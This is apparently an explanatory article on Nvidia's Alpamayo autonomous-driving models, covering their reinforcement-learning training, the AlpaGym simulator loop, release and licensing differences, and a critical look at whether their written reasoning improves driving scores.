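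The grade also measures agreement with a label, so it can reward text that repeats the label's flaws. In one of the paper's examples, two pedestrians are about to clear the car's path. Before reinforcement learning, the model's text describes the car waiting but doesn't anticipate that it can soon move. Afterwards, the text again starts with the car waiting, then adds, "After they clear the path, the ego vehicle accelerates and continues straight". The researchers present this as an improvement, and it does anticipate the next move. But it breaks the CoC rules by adding a later driving decision, as the text from the all-way stop did. If the labels contain such sentences, a grader that compares texts with labels will give high marks to texts that include them.

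The consistency score has the same weakness as the grade, because the rules used to measure it were also used to calculate the reward in training. The strongest result in the table is therefore the fall in path error from 2.12 to 1.92 metres, which was measured without the grader or the matching rules.

It is uncertain how well these gains carry over to larger models. In its August fact sheet, Nvidia cites the 45% and 37% improvements without mentioning that they come from a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Nvidia did not use reinforcement learning to train the released Alpamayo 1, but did use it for Alpamayo 1.5. The newer model's AlpaSim score is 1.37, compared with 0.73 for Alpamayo 1, but it also has a newer backbone, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference.

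### AlpaGym: training on what happens next

All the training described in the paper starts from situations that a human driver got into. During reinforcement learning, the model generates its own text and path, but the scene then ends, so the model never has to continue from where its path would have taken the car. In closed-loop driving it does have to continue, and small errors build up.

AlpaGym, which Nvidia announced in May 2026, removes this limit by training the model inside the AlpaSim simulator. The documentation for Nvidia's *AlpaGym* sets out the loop:

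1. The model drives through a scene in AlpaSim, which sends it the route as well as camera images and the car's motion.
2. AlpaGym scores the completed drive.
3. The training program uses the scores for a GRPO update and sends the new weights to the machines that run the model in the simulator.

A rollout is now a whole drive instead of one text and one path. If the car enters a bend slightly too fast, drifts wide and leaves the road three seconds later, the reward reflects all of it. But a single reward covers many decisions, so it shows that the drive went badly but not which trajectory was at fault. The network can learn that only from comparisons across many drives.

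In its guide for developers, Nvidia suggests starting with a simple reward:

reward = progress − 10 × collision − 5 × off-road − 0.01 × distance from the recorded path

The distance term is small enough to let the model depart from the human's path when there is a good reason. The other weights imply a trade-off between progress and safety. If a full drive earns 1 for progress and a car that never moves earns 0, then, leaving out the distance term, driving on has a higher expected reward than staying put as long as the risk of a collision is below roughly 10%. Accepting a risk close to that would be reckless on a real road. A drive that waits and then proceeds safely earns more than either, but GRPO can reinforce it only if the model produces such a drive. Nvidia describes the reward as a starting point and advises developers to add terms for the failures they see.

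The behaviour of the other traffic matters just as much. In the paper's AlpaSim tests, other vehicles repeated their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle did. If the ego vehicle braked earlier than the human driver had, a recorded car behind could run into it. A heavy penalty for any collision would then discourage the model from braking. AlpaGym comes with a learned traffic model whose vehicles react to the ego vehicle, according to Nvidia's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* (2026).

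The sample reward has no term for the reasoning text, so it can improve the driving without keeping the text consistent with the path. In the paper's experiment, rewarding the text without also rewarding consistency made the text match the path less well, and rewarding only the driving could have the same effect. Developers who want to rely on the text would need to include a consistency reward and check the consistency score during training.

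AlpaGym is still at an early stage. Among Nvidia's models, it supports only Alpamayo 1.5, and training that model takes at least two graphics processors. The full set of simulated scenes takes up about 1.5 terabytes of storage. Simulated drives run in parallel with updates to the network, so some drives come from a slightly older version of it. Nvidia recommends tracking how far behind they are.

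Nvidia has not published a comparison of a model before and after AlpaGym training. Its guide explains how to run the training, export the resulting model and drive it through a scene, but leaves proper testing on unseen scenes to the developer.

### Evidence from other closed-loop training

The best available evidence for training in AlpaSim comes from a different method and a much simpler model. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied why driving models fail at ordinary junction turns and found that a small error in direction was often enough to cause failure. When they rotated the car by four degrees at the entrance to a junction, in whichever direction did more harm, three models failed between about a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise completed. Moving the car five centimetres sideways had almost no effect.

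They then took the open-source lane-keeping model from openpilot, which isn't designed for such turns, and trained 5% of its parameters. Training on recorded drives raised the share of turns it completed in AlpaSim from 19% to 51%. Next, they used a method called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). The model drove in AlpaSim, a teacher labelled the situations it got into with what it should have done, and the model learned to imitate those labels. This raised its success rate to 76%.

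Only part of that last gain came from the model's own driving. Without the training examples from situations it had reached by itself, its success rate in AlpaSim was 9 percentage points lower. The difference was 14 points in Odyssey and 15 in HUGSIM, two simulators where the researchers had done no training. So the model learned more from its own mistakes than how to exploit AlpaSim.

The openpilot results support the reasoning behind AlpaGym, but they don't show how well AlpaGym works. DAgger gives the model a correct action for every situation, while GRPO gives it one score for a whole drive, which is a much weaker signal. The openpilot model also writes no reasons, so the results don't show whether a model's stated reasons would stay consistent with the path it drives.

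Reinforcement learning can improve a model's driving in simulation even if the model doesn't drive in simulation during training. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) used it to adapt a model's paths to NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short plans without letting the model continue driving afterwards. In AlpaSim, the model's off-road rate fell from 24% to 12%, and its at-fault score rose from 0.27 to 0.37 kilometres between incidents. A useful test of AlpaGym would therefore compare it with reinforcement learning on recorded scenes, which takes less compute, as well as with no reinforcement learning.

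Such a test should also use a simulator other than AlpaSim. Gao and colleagues compared three benchmarks using five models whose developers had already used one of them for training or reporting results. The models completed 64% of turns on the benchmark their developers had used and 36% on the other two. Alpamayo 1.5 completed 66% of turns in AlpaSim, 42% in HUGSIM and 28% in Odyssey. If AlpaGym raised only the AlpaSim figure, the model might simply have learned more about AlpaSim.

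## What did Alpamayo 1.5 and 2 Super change, and how open are the models?

Nvidia released three large Alpamayo models between December 2025 and August 2026. Alpamayo 1.5 is the same size as Alpamayo 1, but developers can give it route instructions and ask it questions about a scene. Alpamayo 2 Super is more than three times as large and can also use video from behind the car. The table combines Nvidia's August fact sheet with the model cards.

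| | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 2 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 10 billion | 34 billion |
| Backbone | Cosmos-Reason | Cosmos-Reason2 | Cosmos 3 Super Reasoner |
| Cameras | 4 | 4 by default, but variable | Up to 7, in all directions |
| Inputs | Video, recent motion, a standard prompt | Also route instructions and questions | Same as 1.5 |
| Outputs | Trajectory, reasoning text | Also answers to questions | Also meta-actions, boxes around objects and training labels |
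| Reinforcement learning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training video | 80,000 hours | 80,000 hours | About 115,000 hours |
| Current licence for the weights | OpenMDW-1.1 | OpenMDW-1.1 | OpenMDW-1.1 |

### What the first release left out

The model Nvidia released offers less than the paper *Alpamayo-R1* describes. Nvidia's *Alpamayo 1*, the guide in the model's code repository, lists the differences. The release has the paper's architecture, its 6.4-second trajectories and the weights from supervised fine-tuning, but no weights from reinforcement learning. The model also can't take route instructions, output meta-actions or answer general questions, abilities Nvidia had experimented with but left out of the release.

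The lack of route instructions is a serious limit for a taxi. At a junction where the car could go left, right or straight on, nothing in the sixteen images shows where the passenger wants to go. The model can only predict the direction from clues such as the car's lane or whether it is already slowing down.

The missing reinforcement learning may also have affected how well the text matched the driving. On the model's discussion page, the user dedarrow reported that the reasoning often contradicted the path in AlpaSim. For example, the reasoning was to nudge left past a parked car, but the path curved right, which led to collisions. The user got the same result on two different kinds of computer, so a hardware fault is unlikely, and asked whether the missing training was the cause. That explanation would fit the mismatches in Nvidia's much smaller test model before reinforcement learning,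 but the post gives no failure rate for Alpamayo 1.

Nvidia added code for both kinds of training in April 2026, so developers can apply reinforcement learning to Alpamayo 1 themselves. The guide still warns that the model is a research tool. It lacks important sensor inputs and backup safety mechanisms, and Nvidia has not validated it to automotive standards.

### A new backbone and reinforcement learning in 1.5

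For Alpamayo 1.5, Nvidia replaced the backbone with Cosmos-Reason2, a newer version of its vision-language model for physical scenes, and trained the model with reinforcement learning before releasing it. Nvidia said in March that this training especially improved the model's reasoning, the accuracy of its paths and the agreement between the two.

The model card in Nvidia's software catalogue repeats the 45% and 37% gains from the paper's 0.5-billion-parameter model. They appear beside an internal note to update the number once there is a 10-billion-parameter model, followed by "Reminder not to publish". The figures therefore don't measure the effect of reinforcement learning on Alpamayo 1.5, so they don't help to separate the effects of the two changes.

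The same card lists 17 public datasets that Nvidia added to its own training data. One is ROADWork, the collection of roadwork scenes behind *WorkDrive*. Another is LingoQA, which Nvidia also uses as a benchmark to compare the model's answers with those of general-purpose models. Training on LingoQA's training questions is legitimate if the test questions are kept separate, but it gives Alpamayo an advantage over models that have not trained on them. A high LingoQA score is therefore weaker evidence that the new backbone interprets unfamiliar streets better.

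### The same scene with a different instruction

The most useful addition for a robotaxi is probably the route instruction. With *g* for the instruction, the model now learns

p(*r*, τ | *o*, *g*)

so the reasoning *r* and the trajectory τ can both change while the images and recent motion *o* stay the same. Nvidia's example of an instruction is "turn left in 200m". In Radiance Fields' *Inside NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, NuRec, and AlpaDreams*, an interview with Nvidia's Matt Cragun, another example is asking the model to take an upcoming exit.

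The example below shows how such a change affects the path of a car travelling at 8 m/s, about 20 metres before a junction. The controls are invented, but they use Alpamayo's format.

| Instruction | Controls | Position after 6.4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Continue straight | Constant speed, no curvature | 51 m ahead, facing forwards |
| Turn left in 20 m | Brake at 1 m/s² for 30 steps, then hold 5 m/s with a curvature of 0.083 per metre for 34 steps | 31 m ahead and 10 m to the left, facing 81° to the left |

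The instruction also changes which parts of the scene matter. An oncoming car in its own lane is irrelevant if the ego vehicle goes straight, but it is a reason to yield before turning left. A good model would then write a different reason and wait, so its path would differ from both rows of the table.

An instruction given early may have little visible effect. At town speeds, a turn 200 metres away lies beyond the end of the planned path, so the model can only prepare for it, for instance by changing lanes. The navigation software has to keep updating the distance as the car approaches.

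Alpamayo 2 Super has an optional setting that strengthens the effect of an instruction, called classifier-free guidance. In the usual form of this method, the action expert predicts its velocity both with and without the instruction at each step, then exaggerates the difference:

guided velocity = *f*(without *g*) + *w* × [*f*(with *g*) − *f*(without *g*)]

Setting *w* to 1 gives the ordinary prediction with the instruction, and setting it to 2 makes the instruction count twice as much. A high value could make the car more likely to make the instructed turn, but also less likely to wait for a pedestrian. Nvidia's sample setup for simulated driving leaves this setting off, partly because it requires a second graphics processor.

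Changing only the instruction is also a convenient way to test the model. Nvidia suggests doing this to explore what would have happened if the car had taken another route. Because the output varies from run to run, a tester would need to generate many paths for each instruction and compare the two sets. The catalogue card lists scores for planning, simulated driving and answering questions, but not for how often the path follows the instruction or how often the model correctly refuses an unsafe instruction.

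Nvidia (2026) also claimed in its March press release that vehicles can learn more effectively from rare events when developers replay them with a different prompt. A new prompt can change what the model does in that replay, but it does not change the model's weights. Developers have to train the model on the corrected example if it is to behave differently next time without the prompt.

### Variable cameras and questions about a scene

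Alpamayo 1.5 accepts a variable number of cameras and lets developers set the cameras' parameters, so carmakers can use it on cars with different camera arrangements without redesigning the network. However, according to Nvidia's model card, it was "primarily trained and only tested" with four cameras and 0.4 seconds of video. A carmaker using six cameras would have to test for itself how well the model drives.

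Developers can also ask the model questions about the video. At the junction with the road worker described earlier, they could ask who has stopped the cross traffic. A correct answer would show that the model can interpret the worker's role when prompted, but not that it took the worker into account when planning its path, because the answer comes from a separate run with a different prompt. Developers can also use questions to search recordings, for instance to find every clip in which someone is directing traffic.

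### A larger model with a view behind the car

Nvidia described Alpamayo 2 Super in May as a 32-billion-parameter model, and many reports repeated the figure. That figure is for the backbone alone, and the 2.3-billion-parameter action expert brings the total to about 34 billion. Nvidia corrected its press release, but the copy on its investor site still had the old figure in August. The download page lists an automatic count of 36 billion.

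The view behind the car matters most when it changes lanes or merges. If a car in the next lane is 30 metres back and 10 m/s faster, it will draw level in three seconds, less than halfway through the planned trajectory. Alpamayo 1's four cameras point forwards and to the sides, so they can miss the approaching car. Alpamayo 2 Super can use up to seven views, and Nvidia's path-planning example uses six, including two that face backwards.

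Nvidia's sample setup for driving the model in AlpaSim uses only the old set of four cameras, none of them rear-facing. If Nvidia used the same setup for its published AlpaSim score, that score doesn't measure the benefit of the wider view. Outsiders could measure that benefit by running the same scenes with and without the rear cameras, if the scenes include enough lane changes with fast traffic behind.

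Developers can pass the larger model's meta-actions to a conventional planner, use them to search recordings for manoeuvres, or use them to check whether a trajectory fits its stated intention. In Nvidia's sample code, though, requesting a meta-action returns reasoning text but no trajectory. To compare a meta-action with a trajectory, developers have to run the model again, and the second run generates its own reasoning. A mismatch could then mean that the model chose differently in each run, rather than that it contradicted itself within one.

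Boxes around objects, which Nvidia calls 2D grounding, make the text easier to check. If the model mentions a worker but draws a box around a traffic cone, a reviewer can see the mistake. Nvidia measures the boxes by intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes divided by the total area they cover. Alpamayo 2 Super averaged 0.71 on an internal test, compared with 0.17 for Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model of about the same size. For two boxes of equal size, 0.71 corresponds to a sideways shift of about 17% of their width, and 0.17 to about 71%. Alpamayo 2 Super therefore usually locates the object it names much more precisely, at least on data like Nvidia's, but a reviewer can't tell from the box whether the object influenced the path.

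Nvidia combines the boxes with its automatic Chain of Causation labels, so a label can point to the cones or the worker it mentions. The company says this can cut the time to label a collection from months to days. That is plausible for writing the labels, but people still have to check them, and how long that takes depends on how many are wrong.

### Weights and code that companies can use

How open Alpamayo is depends on the part, and the terms for the weights have changed over time. Nvidia's *Alpamayo R1 10B* (2025), the original model card, allowed only non-commercial use and directed companies to request a commercial licence. By August 2026, Nvidia had put all three large models under OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence for AI models from the Linux Foundation. Some older documents have not been updated. The guide for Alpamayo 1 still prohibits using the model in products, but according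 to the August fact sheet, the newer licence replaces that text.

Under OpenMDW-1.1, a company can retrain the models and sell the results without asking Nvidia. The licence puts no conditions on the models' output, so a carmaker can freely use the labels and trajectories they produce, including to train a smaller model. A company that passes the models on has to include the licence and the notices of origin, and it can lose its rights if it starts certain patent or copyright lawsuits.

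Nvidia's source code for the models is under Apache 2.0, a widely used open-source licence. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, hasn't approved OpenMDW-1.1. The fact sheet therefore describes Alpamayo as having open weights and open-source code, and lists "Alpamayo is open source" as a mistake.

The licence lets other chipmakers use the weights. Renesas, a Japanese chipmaker, says in *Alpamayo1.5-10B* that it is preparing a version of Alpamayo 1.5 for its R-Car chips, but it has set no release date. If that version works well, a carmaker could use Nvidia's model without buying Nvidia's in-car computer.

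### Private recordings and a public dataset that expires

The training data is much less open. Nvidia keeps the recordings behind all three models private and describes them only in general terms. It publishes a separate dataset of 306,152 20-second clips, about 1,700 hours in total, from 25 countries and more than 2,500 cities. That is 1.5% as much video as Nvidia used for Alpamayo 2 Super and 2.1% as much as it used for Alpamayo 1.5. The public share of the reasoning labels is far smaller.

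To download the public clips, users must accept a stricter licence than the one for the weights. Nvidia can revoke it, and it allows only internal development of self-driving and driver-assistance systems with Nvidia technology. Renesas can adapt the weights for its own chips, but a company that wants to retrain the model on Nvidia's clips for a rival's hardware would need to check whether the data licence allows it. The licence also forbids sharing the clips, identifying people in them, surveillance and use by law enforcement.

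The permission also ends 12 months after the first download. If a university team downloads the clips in January and submits a paper in November, it can't use them under that licence for an extra experiment that reviewers request the following February. Other researchers can obtain their own copies while Nvidia still offers the dataset, but the team can't give them an archived copy to ensure that everyone tests on the same files.

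The reconstructed street scenes for AlpaSim have their own, similar Nvidia licence. Cosmos Drive Dreams, a collection of synthetic driving scenes, is under CC-BY-4.0, which lets people share and adapt it if they credit the source. It is the easiest of these datasets to reuse, but synthetic scenes can't replace recordings of how people really drive.

### Is there a hosted version?

The August fact sheet is inconsistent about whether Alpamayo is available as a ready-to-run service. Its summary lists Alpamayo 1.5 as available through NIM, Nvidia's system for packaging models this way, but the fact sheet later states twice that no NIM version exists and that users have to host the model themselves.

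Nvidia's catalogue lists a NIM container for Alpamayo 1.5, a software package of about 21 gigabytes that Nvidia last updated on 26 August 2026. Customers download it and run it on their own or rented computers, rather than sending video over the internet to a model that Nvidia runs. The fact sheet says there is no NIM version, but it may be older than the container.

The container's software is under Nvidia's proprietary licence, while the model inside it remains under OpenMDW-1.1. The catalogue also has a separate set of model files, which Nvidia updated in July. The latest version is compressed and has "textonly" in its name. That could mean Nvidia compressed only the language part, or that this version produces no trajectories. A developer who needs trajectories should therefore test it first or use the original weights on Hugging Face.

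Alpamayo 2 Super is available as weights and sample code. On 1 December, Nvidia also included the smaller Alpamayo 2 Edge in its latest group of open models, with uses in farming, construction, mining and logistics.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders who have the weights can study how the models behave, as Gao and colleagues did with Alpamayo 1.5, and how they work internally, as Kim and colleagues did. Anyone with suitable hardware can also run the public clips through a model, change the instruction, cover a camera or look for contradictions like those dedarrow found. Nvidia doesn't have to approve the experiments or their results, although the data licence limits how people may use the clips.

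Outsiders can't rebuild the models from scratch because they lack the recordings and most of the labels. They also can't check how often the private labels name the wrong cause, or whether Nvidia's training data contains scenes very similar to those in its tests. According to Nvidia's developer page, the data used to train and evaluate Alpamayo 1.5 included the public dataset, so the model may have been trained on any given public clip. The safest test would use recordings that a separate group made after the model's release.

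Outsiders also can't check several of Nvidia's results for Alpamayo 2 Super, because the company measured meta-actions on 94,000 internal clips and answers on 8,000 internal questions. Nvidia has published a research paper only for the first model, so for the other two, outsiders depend on model cards and blog posts, which don't always agree. The catalogue gives Alpamayo 1.5 an AlpaSim score of 0.81, while the fact sheet gives 1.37.

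Using what Nvidia has released, a team could apply the public reinforcement-learning code to Alpamayo 1 and compare the model before and after on fresh recordings and in simulation. This would measure the effect of this kind of training on a 10-billion-parameter model, a figure missing from the catalogue card. It would not recreate Alpamayo 1.5, which has a different backbone and learned from private data.

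## Does the reasoning make it drive better?

The best evidence that reasoning improves driving comes from an experiment in *Alpamayo-R1* that changed little except the text. The researchers took a 0.5-billion-parameter model that could already predict paths and trained three versions of it further on the clips with CoC labels. One version learned only the human's path, another learned to write a meta-action such as "steer left" before the path, and the third learned to write the full CoC text first. All three learned from the same clips, so the clips can't explain the differences between them.

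Nvidia tested the models on recordings from regions it had kept out of the training data. The models received images from two front cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto. The table gives minADE6 in metres over six seconds, and its last row shows the results of repeating the experiment with a larger model.

| Test | Path only | Meta-action first | CoC text first | Reduction from the text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
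| Hard cases, 0.5 billion parameters, with route | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 | 12.7% |
| Ordinary cases, 0.5 billion, with route | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 | 4.8% |
| Ordinary cases, 0.5 billion, no route | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 | 1.6% |
| Ordinary cases, 3 billion, no route | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 | 7.0% |

The "up to 12%" improvement in planning that Nvidia has quoted ever since comes from the hard cases. With the same model and the same kind of route information, the gain on hard cases is more than twice as large as on ordinary ones, which fits the idea that reasoning helps most in rare situations.

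Nvidia gives one figure for each version and no error ranges. Two training runs on the same data usually produce slightly different networks, so a gain of 1.6% could easily be chance. A gain of 12.7% is much harder to attribute to chance, and the version with CoC text has the lowest error in every row.

Choosing a manoeuvre before drawing the path, without giving a reason, can provide about half of this improvement or more. This bare meta-action accounts for 6.6 of the 12.6 centimetres on the hard cases, and for 4.9 of the 6.8 with the 3-billion-parameter model. In the small model without a route, though, the meta-action slightly increased the error, perhaps because a wrong choice of manoeuvre commits the model to a wrong path.

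The full text reduces the error by another six centimetres on the hard cases. Some of that improvement may come from the causes it names, but the text is also longer and describes the manoeuvre in more detail. To isolate the effect of the causes, Nvidia would need a version that describes the manoeuvre at the same length without giving a reason. In the roadwork experiment by Jiang and colleagues, too, adding a steering meta-action reduced the error much more than the reasoning text had.

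In the same paper, telling the path-only model the route cut its error on ordinary cases by 14%, about three times as much as the text did for the model that already had the route. In separate tests on general driving, a 7-billion-parameter model had an 11% lower error than one with 0.5 billion. Raising the number of training clips from 500,000 to 2 million, with the same number of training steps, cut the error by less than 1%. On hard cases, the text cut the error by about as much as the larger model did on general driving, and by far more than the extra 1.5 million clips did.

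### Six guesses can hide a bad first choice

minADE6 counts only the best of six paths, which may favour a model that writes text. Suppose a van has stopped in the lane ahead, and human drivers go round it 60% of the time and wait behind it 40% of the time. Model A proposes six paths round the van, while model B proposes three paths round it and three that wait. Suppose also that a path of the right kind is 0.3 metres off on average, and a path of the wrong kind is 5 metres off.

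Model A's average minADE6 is 2.18 metres (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 5), and model B's is 0.3 metres. But the car can follow only one path. If it picks one of the six at random, model A disagrees with the human 40% of the time and model B 50% of the time, so model B is slightly worse at choosing despite its much better score.

Writing text before each path can easily vary a model's proposals, since one run may begin with "Stop behind the van" and the next with "Nudge left to pass the van". Some of the 12.7% could come from these more varied guesses. The error of the most probable path would better show whether reasoning improves driving, but the paper reports it only in the reward experiment, which has no model without reasoning for comparison.

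The comparison also doesn't show whether the text helps during training or while driving. Learning to name the causes may have taught the network to notice cones and pedestrians, in which case it might drive just as well without writing anything. Or the text may guide the path each time. Before reinforcement learning, a model of this size and training failed the consistency check in 38% of cases, which somewhat supports the first explanation. The answer matters in a car because writing the text takes up most of the model's response time.

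### How AlpaSim rebuilds a street

A closed-loop test removes the advantage of six guesses, because the car has to follow one path and continue from wherever it leads. For its closed-loop tests in AlpaSim, Nvidia rebuilds streets from recorded drives using 3D Gaussian splatting. Software fills a model of the street with a very large number of small, soft-edged blobs of colour and adjusts them until the view from each recorded camera position matches the recorded image. It can then draw the street from positions where no camera has been, such as half a metre to the left of a recorded position.

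A central program tracks where everything in the scene is and updates the other programs, according to Radiance Fields' *NVIDIA Unveils AlpaSim at CES*. In the paper's tests, a controller takes each new trajectory, uses a mathematical model of the car to predict its motion a short way ahead, and chooses the controls that best follow the trajectory.

A bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as one, calculates how the car moves in response. Nvidia also lets developers add artificial delays. At 50 km/h, a 0.1-second delay means the car travels another 1.4 metres before its new trajectory arrives.

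The car drives only the beginning of each trajectory before the next one replaces it, so errors in the first few seconds matter most. On the hard cases, the CoC text reduced the error over the first three seconds by 2.5 centimetres, from 0.315 to 0.290 metres, compared with a reduction of 12.6 centimetres over the full six seconds. An open-loop gain of 12% could therefore have a small effect on the road, or a larger one if the model selects the right manoeuvre earlier.

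AlpaSim stops a drive at the first incident. Its score is the average distance between incidents, so if 75 drives cover 6 kilometres in total and 15 end in an incident, the score is 0.4 kilometres. The at-fault score leaves out close encounters from behind.

### Traffic that does not react

The other traffic in the paper's test replays its recorded movements and doesn't react to the model, so a vehicle behind may run into the model's car if the model brakes earlier than the human did. The test can also make the model look safer than it is, because a cyclist who let the human go first will let the model go first too, however aggressively it drives.

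Nvidia chose the 75 test scenes for their dense interactions between road users. Such scenes are a sensible place to look for the benefits of reasoning, but replayed traffic is also least realistic in them.

The researchers also discard any incident in which the car strays more than 4 metres from the recorded path, because the drawn images become unreliable that far away. This limit is slightly more than the width of a 3.5-metre lane. The researchers therefore count an incident if a car drifts two metres and runs over the kerb, but may discard one if a car crosses the oncoming lane and leaves the road on the far side. Neither model in this test received a route, so either could take a different turn from the human at a junction and soon pass the limit.

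### What happened in 75 scenes

The October 2025 version of *Alpamayo-R1* compares the reasoning model with a path-only model that learned from the same clips.

| Measure, as first published | Path only | With reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Left the road | 17 ± 3% | 11 ± 2% |
| Close encounter | 4 ± 3% | 3 ± 2% |
| AlpaSim score | 0.38 ± 0.04 km | 0.50 ± 0.08 km |
| At-fault AlpaSim score | 0.86 ± 0.11 km | 0.87 ± 0.18 km |

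The first row shows a drop from about 13 scenes to about 8, and the second from 3 to about 2. These are the 35% and 25% reductions in the paper's abstract, and the second amounts to less than one scene.

If the ranges are independent standard errors, the 6-point gap in the first row has a standard error of 3.6, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The 0.12-kilometre difference in AlpaSim scores is weaker evidence of a real difference, with a standard error of 0.09 kilometres. The difference in close encounters is well within the noise, as is the 10-metre difference in at-fault scores, which has a standard error of about 210 metres.

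The real uncertainty is probably greater than the published range of 3 points. If each scene were an independent trial and the true rate were 17%, the measured rate would vary by about 4 points either way from one set of 75 scenes to another. The published range therefore probably describes repeated runs on the same scenes and leaves out variation due to Nvidia's choice of scenes. However, both models drove the same scenes, so a scene-by-scene comparison could detect a difference that is not visible in the two averages.

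These results don't rule out a useful improvement either, because with an uncertainty of about 0.2 kilometres, the test could easily miss a true 20% improvement in the at-fault score.

### The 35% changes its meaning

The abstract of the revised *Alpamayo-R1*, from January 2026, reports a 35% reduction in close encounters and no longer mentions cars leaving the road. It gives no reason for the change. Nvidia repeats the new claim in its August fact sheet, but its catalogue card for Alpamayo 1.5 still has the old pair of figures.

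The most likely explanation is that the first version swapped the labels on two columns. *Training Cars to Reason*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the rates of close encounters in the 75 scenes as 17% and 11%. The first version gives those same figures for leaving the road, and a drop from 17% to 11% is a 35% reduction.

The first version's scores also fit the swapped labels better. The path-only model had incidents in 21% of scenes. If only 4 of those 21 percentage points were close encounters, ignoring the ones from behind could remove at most 4 points. The distance between incidents could then rise from 0.38 kilometres to at most 0.47 (0.38 × 21 / 17), but the table gives 0.86.

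With the labels swapped, 17 of the 21 points are close encounters, and 0.86 is possible if about 12 of them came from behind. The same calculation for the reasoning model gives about 6 points out of 14. Converted into scenes, the results would look roughly like this:

| Estimated number of scenes, out of 75 | Path only | With reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Close encounter from behind | 9 | 4 or 5 |
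| Other close encounter | 4 | 4 |
| Left the road | 3 | 2 |

These estimates are approximate because they come from rounded averages with wide ranges. But they explain why the overall score in the original table improved by about 30% while the at-fault score hardly changed. They suggest that nearly all the improvement came from fewer recorded vehicles coming up close behind the car.

That could still reflect better driving. A car that brakes for no good reason is a hazard, and the reasoning model may have matched the human's speed more closely. But in real traffic, most following drivers would have braked. The test gives no evidence that reasoning reduced the incidents the model itself caused.

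In the earlier comparison of flow matching with token-by-token generation, which used the same simulator, changing how the model produces its path more than doubled the at-fault score. The models in that comparison had route information, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the ones here. Nvidia has also driven the reasoning model on city streets without human intervention, but it reports no similar drives by a path-only model.

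### Higher scores from later models

Every Alpamayo model since the paper has written out its reasoning, and the scores have mostly gone up. The table combines the figures Nvidia published in August 2026.

| Test | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 2 Super |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| minADE6 over 6.4 seconds (lower is better) | 1.22 m | 0.916 m | 0.911 m |
| AlpaSim score (higher is better) | 0.73 km | 1.37 ± 0.10 km | 1.50 ± 0.13 km |
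| Reasoning about rare scenes (higher is better) | | 0.414 | 0.433 |
| LingoQA (higher is better) | | 74.2 | 79.2 |

For Alpamayo 2 Super, the open-loop test used 1,434 difficult samples from the public dataset, and the AlpaSim test used 913 reconstructed scenes. These scores aren't comparable with the paper's, which come from private recordings and the 75 hand-picked scenes. For example, the 0.5-billion-parameter model's error was 0.868 metres on Nvidia's private hard cases, and Alpamayo 1's was 1.22 metres on the public ones, but the lower error doesn't show that the 0.5-billion-parameter model drives better.

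If the 913 AlpaSim drives averaged 150 metres each, they would cover about 137 kilometres. Over that distance, the models' scores would correspond to roughly 188 incidents for Alpamayo 1, 100 for Alpamayo 1.5 and 91 for Alpamayo 2 Super. Many of these would be close encounters rather than crashes, in scenes that Nvidia describes as long-tail driving, so the rate is a poor guide to an ordinary trip.

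Alpamayo 1.5 has a 25% lower open-loop error than Alpamayo 1 and an 88% higher AlpaSim score. But it also combines a new backbone, more training data, reinforcement learning and the ability to follow a route, so the scores don't show how much each change helped. If the tests gave Alpamayo 1.5 its route, some of the improvement may come from that information alone. In the paper's controlled comparison, providing a route cut the reasoning model's open-loop error by 17%.

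None of these changes shows how much reasoning helps, because both models reason. Measuring that would require comparing two models that differ only in whether they reason, since any other difference could also affect how well they drive.

The AlpaSim test may also have changed. In May, Nvidia's *What are the best tools for AV engineers* (2026) gave a score of 0.81 over 910 scenes for "the Alpamayo open VLA model", without specifying the version. The catalogue attributes the same 0.81 to Alpamayo 1.5, which scores 1.37 in the August table. If both scores came from the same weights, the 69% increase came from a change in the scenes, the simulator or the settings.

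Alpamayo 1's score of 0.73 has no error range, unlike the other two scores, so it may come from an older round of testing. If 0.73 and 0.81 came from the same test and 1.37 from a newer one, the improvement from Alpamayo 1 to 1.5 would be about 11%. Anyone with the hardware can measure the improvement directly by running both sets of weights through the same version of AlpaSim.

Nvidia reconstructed the test scenes from the public dataset it also used to develop Alpamayo 1.5, so the model may have learned from some of the same drives unless Nvidia kept them out of its training.

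### Better answers, similar driving

The step from Alpamayo 1.5 to 2 Super is more informative about reasoning, although it isn't a controlled experiment. The newer model has more than three times as many parameters and gives better text answers. Its LingoQA score rose by five points, and its score for explaining rare scenes rose by 4.6%. Its open-loop error fell by five millimetres, or about half a percent. The AlpaSim scores differ by 0.13 kilometres, give or take about 0.16, so they aren't clear evidence that the newer model drives better.

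A larger model with better explanations therefore drove barely better on these tests. This may be because the action expert stayed the same size, though the pruning experiments described earlier suggest it has spare capacity. Another possible reason is that the AlpaSim scores leave out the benefit of the rear cameras, which Nvidia's sample setup omits. A third is that the tests measure the skills needed in common traffic, where Alpamayo 1.5 already reasons well enough.

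GPT-5.5 scored 0.502 on the benchmark for explaining rare scenes, ahead of Alpamayo 2 Super at 0.433. That doesn't show that GPT-5.5 could have driven through those scenes, and Nvidia gives no driving result for it. Nvidia says in the same fact sheet that Alpamayo 2 Super ranks first across all the autonomous-driving benchmarks the company evaluated, which can be true only if the ranking for this benchmark excludes general-purpose models.

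They do count in LingoQA, where Alpamayo 2 Super came first among 37 models. It scored seven points more than Qwen3-VL, a general model of similar size, and 15 more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The named rivals also include OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is much older than GPT-5.5, the model that won the reasoning comparison. Training on LingoQA probably explains some of the lead, since Nvidia had already used it to train Alpamayo 1.5.

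### Outside tests

Outsiders have published less favourable results than Nvidia has. In AlpaSim drives that dedarrow described, Alpamayo 1 reasoned correctly but steered against that reasoning and collided. That report gives no failure rate, so it can't establish whether the text helped more often than the path contradicted it.

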